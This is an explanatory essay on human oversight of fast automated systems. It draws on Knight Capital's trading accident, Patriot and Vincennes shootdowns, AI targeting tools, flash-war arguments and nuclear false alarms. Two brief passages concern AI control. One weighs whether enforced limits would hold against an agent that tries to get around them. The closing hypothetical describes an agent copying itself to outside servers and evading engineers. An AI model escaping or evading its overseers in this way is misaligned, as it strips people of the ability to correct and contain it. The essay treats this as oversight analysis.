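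An even simpler check would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in. Power Peg traded an average of nearly 1.9 million shares for each small customer order, so even a very loose limit on the difference would have caught the error. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

Most of Knight's other checks came before orders reached SMARS, so they missed the fault, which arose inside it. A cap on prices didn't apply to these 212 orders because customers had sent them before the market opened. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much.

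Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when staff accidentally left test data in a system that then traded on it. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 accident, in its first case under the market access rule.

### Why Knight couldn't take the trades back

Exchanges can cancel mistaken trades, and Knight's hadn't yet settled. But under the clearer rules that followed the flash crash, the NYSE cancelled trades in only six of the 140 securities it reviewed, those whose prices had moved at least 30% from the opening. The Lincoln Daily News (2012) reports that Knight asked the SEC for an exemption so it wouldn't have to buy back so many shares, and that the SEC refused.

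There was a good case for refusing to cancel all the trades. The firms and investors on the other side had traded normally and may have made further trades based on the results, so cancelling everything would have moved part of Knight's loss onto them. Knight instead sold its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount. It survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million in return for shares they could convert into 73% of the company (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

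### Automatic limits and human discussion

Two months after the accident, the SEC invited exchanges, brokers and software experts to discuss kill switches. Some of the proposed switches would have been automatic, with the exchange cutting off any firm that exceeded a preset limit. According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the industry group SIFMA, the participants all liked the general idea but couldn't agree on a design.

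Lou Steinberg, the technology chief of the broker TD Ameritrade, wanted a "human discussion" before anyone cut a firm off in some cases. He feared that a wrong shutdown would itself disrupt the market, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012). An exchange can't easily tell a runaway program from a firm with many customers that day. But Knight's example weakens the case for talking first, because the exchange phoned several times and the program kept trading during the calls. A possible compromise is for the automatic limit to pause the firm immediately, with the discussion taking place before trading resumes.

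Two exchange companies, Direct Edge and Bats, introduced automatic and manual kill switches that November. *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) quotes critics who worried that exchanges would set the limits too high to matter.

A later accident at Citigroup in London shows why that worry was reasonable. On 2 May 2022 a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion. The software produced 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, all of which the trader overrode.

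The hard blocks stopped $248 billion, and other automatic controls caught much of the rest. The trading software was spreading the sale over the whole day, so the trader had time to notice the mistake and cancel after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and it lost $48 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, one monitoring team failed to pass on 284 alerts and another sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

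Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total size of such an order, but the London desk didn't. London's limit for each stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. Badly chosen limits are still common, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable thresholds among the problems at brokers.

### What carries over to AI agents

Both accidents support putting firm limits between a program and the outside world, where they work before an action takes effect. If a company sets a spending limit only in its instructions to an AI agent, a fault in the agent may defeat the limit, much as the fault in SMARS arose downstream of Knight's checks. If the company's payment system enforces the limit, it works whatever has gone wrong inside the agent.

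But Power Peg did nothing to keep itself running. It didn't reroute or disguise its orders, and it would have stayed off once someone switched it off. The case therefore can't show how well a limit would hold against an agent that tries to get around it.

The Knight case also does not prove that people with a stop button are always too slow. Knight was one firm with unusually poor controls, and it became famous because its response failed. Traders elsewhere told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms can typically halt a runaway program with a single command. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the previous year, said even a delay of a minute or two would have been surprising.

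## Air defence and AI-assisted targeting

Knight's staff could have stopped their program without putting anyone in danger. Air defence operators have no option that safe. Holding fire may let a missile kill the soldiers they are protecting, and firing may kill a friendly pilot. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

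The Patriot air defence system is largely automatic because an incoming missile can leave people too little time to decide. Armed forces have since begun using AI to suggest targets for air strikes. People usually have more time for those decisions, but the software may suggest more targets than they can properly study.

### Two friendly aircraft

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado bomber descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the plane as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery.

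The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes many problems that occurred at once. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado matched them. Friendly aircraft should answer a coded radio query automatically, but this one didn't, probably because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the other air traffic.

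The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Other sources give much shorter times. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives less than ten seconds between detecting the Tornado and hitting it. The inquiry had the plane's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure is the best for this shootdown. The ten-second figure may refer to the veto period in Patriot's automatic mode.

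The crew decided to launch the missile, but their decision added little to the computer's classification. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports.

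Commanders then added a safeguard to allow a second look at each target before the system could engage it. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that this failed on 2 April, after radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the non-existent target and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

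Central Command instead found that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and each became more confident because of the others' reports. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries could report the same false missile as a result of the same fault. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft.

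### Why armies automated air defence

In a hypothetical example, a radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second, which gives 40 seconds until impact. If the defending missile must launch 15 seconds before impact, the crew has 25 seconds to decide. If five missiles arrive together, the crew has five seconds for each. Hawley writes that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for people to control each step, and that a large attack could overwhelm a crew that tried.

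Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only after a person authorises it (a human in the loop), or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it (a human on the loop). Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it gives the crew few points at which to influence what the computer does. Engineers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and a radar can more easily mistake one object for another.

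Patriot's automation worked as the army intended against ballistic missiles in 2003. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of the interceptions as successful and the ninth as probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

But coalition aircraft also made 41,000 flights, and the board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million chances and the computer misclassified only one in a million, it would produce two false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly one alarm in five would be a friendly plane. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were in fact against friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt an alarm even after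 working for weeks without seeing the computer make a mistake.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army told crews not to use its automatic mode. After the mode seemed to work against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the army relied on it more, while giving crews less training and staffing them with less experienced people. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, and was not surprised when a general asked in 2004 how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

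The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system. It said the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the crews were fighting. Hawley also wants better-trained crews but doubts that anyone can stay alert enough to supervise such a system reliably. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

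*Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced crews could have prevented many of these errors, because they had so little time and information to overrule the computer. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or taught crews about it. The study blames a purchasing process in which soldiers tried the software only after its basic design was final.

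A minute was probably enough time for an alert crew with working communications to hold fire on the Tornado. The British board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly plane. The failure was therefore mainly one of organisation rather than machine speed. However, the same battery also had to defend against salvos of ballistic missiles, where machine speed is the problem.

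After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected pilots, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending.

### Too many targets to study

Air defence operators have to respond before an incoming missile arrives. People reviewing a list of possible targets usually have no such deadline, although some of the people and vehicles on the list may move. If reviewers have only seconds for each one, it is generally because someone wants a certain number of strikes per day.

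Reports from Gaza describe that kind of pressure. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said marked Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said that the targets "never end" and that another 36,000 were waiting. Another described spending about 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. The officers said that they often checked only that the target was a man, even though the military knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

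One person would need 200 hours to review 36,000 names at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the officer's "dozens" meant 48 targets a day, the officer spent 16 minutes a day reviewing them. An eight-hour shift with no other duties would have allowed ten minutes for each. On these figures, people had time to look more closely, but their commanders wanted the decisions sooner.

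The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to the Guardian that month. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

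The military's and the officers' accounts of what Lavender does are hard to reconcile. Their accounts of human review could both be true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing their work. A few anonymous interviews can't establish how common 20-second reviews were, and a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show that one took place. Records of how long analysts spent on each target would be much better evidence than either.

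Maven, the best-known American system, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video and grew into software that gathers many kinds of intelligence and suggests targets. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that a US targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Signing off at this stage isn't the same as ordering a strike, so these figures don't measure all the scrutiny a target receives.

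Officials have consistently said that people make the targeting decisions. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that a person checked the output at every step. In March 2026, during the US air campaign against Iran, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when. Neither statement covers how long a person spends on a target or how often reviewers reject one.

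An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a reviewer can't read all the intelligence behind an AI-generated target list at the speed of an operation. They can still catch obvious mistakes, such as a type of target they'd never expect, but they can't check whether the software's reasoning was sound.

Mistakes in AI-generated target lists may also be less varied than human ones. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, while thousands of weapons running the same software may. Similarly, if targeting software wrongly treats some pattern of phone calls as a sign of militancy, it may flag everyone with that pattern. A reviewer who looks at each name separately for 20 seconds has little chance of noticing the shared pattern.

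### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he warned that automated forces could escalate a conflict into a "flash war" too quickly for people to control.

The argument is that if one country's weapons react faster because nobody has to approve each shot, its rivals have a reason to remove human approval too, even if they don't trust the machines. Each side can test its own weapons but not how they will interact with the enemy's. In a crisis, one system could make a mistake or do something the other side's designers never expected. The other system would respond as programmed, and the first would respond to that. If each exchange took ten seconds and it took ten minutes to reach a leader who could order a halt, 60 exchanges could happen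 in that time.

Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that one exchange could pause all E-mini trading during the flash crash, while armies at war have no authority that both sides obey. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no good way to call a timeout in a war.

People can also follow vague orders that software may handle badly. Scharre's example is a soldier whose commander says to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. The soldier may not know exactly what that means but will understand what the commander fears. Scharre adds in his 2016 report that a government might send armed autonomous drones to patrol during a crisis because no pilot would be at risk. One of the drones could then start the fighting on its own.

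One objection to the flash war scenario is that nothing like it has ever happened. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's university, concedes that there is little historical evidence about how such weapons affect a crisis, and that forecasts can easily be mistaken for data. But it argues that defence planners have long had to make predictions from limited evidence. That is a good reason to prepare for a flash war, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

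Lindsay (2023) is more dismissive, writing that war "at machine speed" is ten years away and always will be. He points out that as armed forces have come to depend more on information technology, they have also had more trouble with coordination and fought more drawn-out conflicts. A faster missile launch doesn't make an entire war faster. But Patriot and the automatic defences on US warships have been able to fight at machine speed within a narrow area for decades. It is unclear how far that area will grow, and AI has improved a great deal since Lindsay wrote.

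Unlike trading programs, weapons also have to travel to their targets, and they run out. Scharre notes that a malfunctioning drone can attack only until its ammunition is gone. Two automated forces might therefore fight a short, destructive battle and then stop, leaving their leaders to decide whether to send more forces. That is less frightening than a war with no human decisions. But the leaders would be deciding after their soldiers had died, possibly without knowing that a software error had started the battle, and they couldn't cancel it the way exchanges cancelled trades in 2010.

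*Preventing a flash war*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a treaty requiring circuit breakers that would make all AI weapons pause or scale back when fighting escalates too quickly. The treaty would measure escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Surveillance would continue during the pause so that commanders could see what was happening.

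An aggressor might seize what it wanted while staying just below the limit. The Center answers that the measure could include subtler kinds of aggression and that defenders could still respond proportionately. It accepts that defenders might lose some early battles because of a pause, and thinks this is better than a wider war. One harder problem is that the number of fronts changes over hours or days, so it would be a poor trigger for something that happens in seconds. Another is that neither side could easily check that the other's software contained the pause, or that nobody had recently removed it. The Center cites the chemical weapons treaty as a precedent, but inspectors can count and destroy chemical stockpiles, while an army can copy or change software in minutes.

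A country can do more by limiting how long its own weapons may search, how far they may go or how many shots they may fire, and this requires no agreement with the enemy. Scharre's 2016 report compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator launches it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours, and the operator may not be able to call it back. If both mistook civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to find a civilian radar. Such limits can keep a country's machines from answering every shot, though they can't stop the enemy from shooting.

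Automated forces that are already close together in a crisis could plausibly start a flash war. It is much less plausible that a whole war would escalate to its end before leaders had a chance to intervene.

### What US policy requires

American officials often say that they want a human in the loop. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this is a common view among senior officers but not official policy. The main rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A revision in January 2023 kept that wording. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot or specify how long they should have to think.

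The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before the department develops it and again before it enters service. The rules also require realistic testing and controls that let trained operators understand what the system is doing. Defensive systems that a person supervises don't need the senior review if they protect bases, ships or vehicles with people on board from attacks that come very quickly or in large numbers. Armies originally automated air defence to deal with these kinds of attack.

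Software that only suggests targets isn't an autonomous weapon under this definition, because a person selects the target. A drone that chooses its own target may therefore need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, while a program that suggests 80 targets an hour to a tired analyst may not.

Hawley's experience suggests that general wording has limited effect. For about 20 years, automated air defences had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody clearly defined. He says the requirement had little influence on their design, and that developers could claim to meet it with not much more than "a warm body" at the controls.

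In early 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised the question of who should set limits on the military use of AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it didn't want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. The dispute was partly about whether a supplier could make human involvement a condition of sale, since the department can change its own policy.

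Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a more precise standard than "appropriate", giving a person at least five seconds to consider each decision, with an exception for urgent defence. The group bases this on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars and soldiers identifying targets. It argues that people can't understand a situation in under three seconds, and that delays of around ten seconds begin to do harm. The group also wants the government to certify systems before buying them, because by the time a weapon is in service, its design has largely determined whether people can oversee it.

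A five-second minimum would prevent the worst kind of rubber-stamping, but it would still let one reviewer approve 720 targets an hour. Both the Tornado crew and the officer who described 20-second reviews had more than five seconds. Certification seems the more useful proposal, since testers could measure how often reviewers catch deliberate mistakes at a given pace.

### Whether adding people makes it worse

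Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2026) that human approval may damage a system designed for machine speed. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and hiding them in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and asks for the belt to go faster.

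Hill and Gerras expect military reviewers to do much the same. They may approve recommendations in batches without knowing what is in each one, accept whatever the AI suggests, or quietly change the settings so that fewer decisions reach them. All three keep recommendations moving while hiding from commanders that the review has stopped working. Meanwhile, each delay makes the next recommendation more out of date. Hill and Gerras conclude that armed forces will need to let AI make some lethal decisions on its own.

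The Cipher Brief article makes a related point about rubber-stamping, which takes time without adding safety. It argues that a country that insists on full human control will lose to an enemy that lets its machines act alone. This assumes that faster decisions win even when they are worse, which nobody has shown for war in general. The argument is most convincing for missile defence, where a late decision is useless, and weakest for target lists of buildings and people, where the speed of the enemy's software usually doesn't determine how soon a decision is needed.

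The Patriot cases support part of the argument. Putting the launchers on standby added a human step, and according to Hawley, an officer's misunderstanding of that step caused the second shootdown. Three groups of people looked at the false missile track, and their agreement made them more confident in their mistake. But the British inquiry found that better information would have helped the Tornado crew. Hill and Gerras show that people work badly when they have too many decisions and too little time, which is a reason to give them fewer decisions but not necessarily to remove them from the process.

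JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, suggests this division of work. It favours active consent over a veto, because people who must agree to an action stay more involved than people who only watch for exceptions. It allows for a veto when there is almost no time left.

The legal reply to Hill and Gerras is that some duties belong to people. The laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call the attack off if they expect excessive harm to civilians. A court can't try software for failing to do so. Scharre compares two weapons to show how autonomy changes the decision. Someone launching a HARM can consider whether the particular radar it targets is next to an apartment block, while someone launching a Harpy can judge only whether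 attacking radars across the whole area is acceptable. Scharre says the commander remains responsible in both cases, but with the Harpy they know less about what they are responsible for.

It would be unfair to put all the blame on a reviewer who had 20 seconds. The Cipher Brief article argues that when reviewers can't properly check the software, more of the responsibility belongs to the developers and testers, and to the commanders and politicians who decided what it could do. Neither Central Command inquiry after the Patriot shootdowns led to the crews being punished. Some of the most important mistakes, such as leaving a known classification problem unfixed, had happened years earlier.

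Accountability can also make people more careful. Cummings describes a flight simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer mistakes caused by trusting the automation too much. But she warns that people feel less responsible when they share a task with others, and may pass some of the responsibility to the computer. Making one person explain a decision may therefore be a better safeguard than adding reviewers who each assume that someone else has checked it.

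For the fastest weapons, the person responsible has to decide before the shooting starts. A commander could allow a Patriot battery to use automatic mode for one hour, in a sector closed to friendly aircraft, after checking the battery's communications and codes. Nobody would need to approve each launch during that hour, but an inquiry could still ask the commander why they had allowed automatic mode.

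## How well people decide when minutes remain

In 2003 a Patriot computer misclassified a British bomber as a missile, and its crew acted on the error. On 3 July 1988 the computer on the cruiser USS Vincennes tracked an airliner correctly, but the crew came to believe it was a fighter diving to attack. The ship shot down the plane, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds. People who received false warnings of nuclear attack held back, though they had only somewhat longer to decide.

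### The climbing airliner

The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the sensor data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system.

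| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded altitude | In the ship's control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator announces a possible F-14 fighter. |
| 6:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its commanders that it means to fire at 20 miles. An officer who has seen the plane rising jumps up and suggests a commercial flight. The captain raises a hand in reply. |
| 6:52 | 22 | 9,200 ft | The crew keeps sending warnings. The captain holds fire. |
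| 6:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | The captain's air defence adviser hears repeated reports that the plane is descending. |
| 6:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The ship fires. Several crew members later remember an altitude of 6,000 to 8,000 feet. |

The F-14 label came from an identifying code that aircraft send by radio in reply to automatic queries. An operator briefly saw a code that Iranian F-14s used. The operator had aimed the query at the airport and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner, so the reply may have come from a military plane on the ground. Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner.

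The altitude reports are harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, couldn't show altitude, but his officers could read it on a small display at each console. One crew member nevertheless called out that the plane was descending, and eventually shouted it. The air defence adviser passed this on to Rogers without checking their own display. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts information that doesn't fit.

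Later analysts have offered a more mundane explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and the old number then belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong plane's speed and altitude. The inquiry's timeline lists this second aircraft at 448 knots. The crew reported a similar speed for the airliner, 445 knots, when it was actually flying at about 380.

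A few more minutes might not have corrected the mistake. More than nine hours after the shootdown, the ship still reported in writing that the plane had been descending at 7,800 feet. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry found that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor.

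The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the plane was no threat, partly because F-14s weren't known for attacking ships and partly because it wasn't flying towards his ship, which made his decision easier than that of the captain whose ship it was approaching. Some of the Sides crew realised that it was an airliner and began yelling about it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter, because even a climbing plane could have attacked and the crew's warnings had gone unanswered. Rogers also had reason to fear waiting too long, because a year earlier the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft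 and 37 sailors had died.

Machine speed still wasn't the main cause of this failure. Reading an altitude takes a second or two, and the correct one was on the consoles for the whole approach. Crist put Rogers' real decision window at less than a minute. That made it harder to recover from the mistake, and the gunboats made recovery harder still by taking up most of Rogers' attention.

### Alarms that people doubted

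On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had accidentally entered the live warning system, according to an official report published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. In the Archive's summary of other records, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens had shown 1,400 approaching missiles. In the usual account, by contrast, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

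The White House had very little time in such cases. After another false alarm from those years, about a missile off the coast of Oregon, the presidential aide William Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. More false warnings followed in 1980. The defence secretary advised President Carter to expect another but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

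The best-known of these safeguards was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he treated it as false. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he reasoned that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, he didn't entirely trust the new system, and radars on the ground detected nothing. After about 23 minutes, the supposed impact time had passed and Petrov relaxed.

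In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Russia in roughly ten minutes. President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch, and he conferred with his military leaders. Within minutes, the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a strike.

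In each case, people could check the warning against other evidence, such as a second set of sensors or the rocket's path. They also had a strong reason to doubt it, because a surprise nuclear attack was very unlikely on any given day. On Vincennes, most of the background information made an attack seem more likely. Iranian boats were shooting at the ship, and intelligence officers had warned of attacks that weekend.

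These cases are weak evidence that people judge nuclear warnings well. Someone who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have the same perfect record, because they were all false. If each of these three alarms had carried a 50% chance of nuclear war, all three would still have ended safely one time in eight. A failure might also have left nobody to study it. Petrov said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism. General George Butler, who later ran the US nuclear bomber and missile force, credited "skill, luck and divine intervention", mostly the last, according to Russia Matters.

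Accidents like the Vincennes shootdown are a sample biased toward mistakes, because a captain who correctly holds fire on an airliner rarely gets a long public inquiry. A better estimate of how well people decide would need records of every serious alarm, including the uneventful ones.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile and an instruction to seek shelter. The state's emergency agency was holding a drill and, to make it realistic, had not told staff in advance. The employee who sent the alert had missed or misunderstood the instruction that it was a test and believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The FCC is the US communications regulator.

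The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that officials received the alert on their own phones and started the cancellation process at 8:10. But they didn't post a correction on social media until 8:20, a minute after Representative Tulsi Gabbard, who had checked with the Hawaii National Guard, posted her own. The correction went out through the alert system at 8:45. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a real one would have landed long before that.

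Noticing the mistake took only three of the 38 minutes. ABC7 reports that staff believed they had to contact FEMA, the federal emergency agency, before sending another alert, and that they didn't reach it until 8:30. The FCC's chairman said that the state agency had no plan for handling a false alert. Its staff had refined the checklist for the missile drill over months of testing, but the checklist didn't cover how to retract a warning.

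### What haste does to a judgment

Psychologists often model a quick judgment as a series of noisy glances at the evidence. Suppose each glance gives the right answer 70% of the time and a person goes with the majority. The majority is right 78% of the time with three glances and 90% with nine, so more time helps, but each additional glance helps less.

The calculation assumes that the glances are independent and more often right than wrong. If a false belief reduces each glance to 40% accuracy, nine glances produce the right answer only 27% of the time, compared with 40% for a single glance. On the Vincennes, most of the crew had already accepted that the plane was an F-14, so further reports were not independent evidence for them.

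People also change their method when they have to hurry. In a 1988 study, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles whose payoffs and probabilities they had to uncover on a computer screen. Given 25 seconds, people mostly worked faster and skipped some information. Given 15 seconds, they also tended to compare all the gambles on one important feature instead of studying each gamble in full. This was often sensible, because in the researchers' simulations a simple shortcut could beat a thorough method that ran out of time. A shortcut does badly when the information it relies on is wrong, as the altitude reports were on Vincennes.

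General Crist had suggested that the US Navy study how stress affects crews on complex warships, and in 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Researchers interviewed experienced officers about real incidents and put crews through simulated ones. They found that officers rarely compared several possible actions. Officers put most of their effort into identifying an approaching aircraft, and once they had decided what it was, the response usually seemed obvious.

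The programme therefore tried to improve how crews understood a situation. Researchers built displays that set out the evidence for and against a contact being hostile and showed how its speed and altitude had changed. Also as part of the programme, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained naval teams to offer their leader information before being asked, and trained the leaders to give short, regular summaries. After the training, these teams did better in simulations than they had before, and better than a comparison group. The simulations couldn't reproduce the fear of dying, so the gains might be smaller in a real battle.

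### When quick judgment is reliable

The best evidence on fast decisions comes from people who make them for a living. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience and examined 156 of their decisions from 32 incidents. The commanders had made many of these decisions in under a minute. In more than 80% of the 156, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually suited it. The researchers saw signs of comparing options side by side in fewer than 12%.

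In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like a simple kitchen fire, but the fire didn't respond as expected. The room was also too hot and strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed shortly afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. The lieutenant attributed the decision to a sixth sense, but Klein thought it came from noticing that the fire didn't match any familiar pattern.

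In interviews like these, people may remember a decision as neater than it was. Tests on chess players provide a partial check. In a small 1988 study by Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall, masters played almost as well at about six seconds a move as at normal speed, while weaker players made many more blunders. But when Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst analysed a large number of grandmaster games in 2003, they found more blunders in the faster ones. Experience seems to reduce the errors caused by hurrying but not eliminate them.

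In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for work on errors in judgment, set out to find where they disagreed about experts' intuition, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must have regular, learnable patterns, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Feeling confident doesn't show that either condition holds. Firefighting largely meets both conditions, because a commander sees many fires and finds out within minutes whether an order worked.

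In an AI emergency that is the first of its kind, staff have no earlier cases to help them recognise what is happening and no prompt feedback on their decisions. Suppose a company discovers that one of its agents has copied itself to servers outside the company. The staff may not learn for weeks whether their response caught every copy. An experienced engineer may still have a strong feeling about what the agent will do next, but that feeling could come from ordinary software faults, in which nothing is trying to avoid the engineer.

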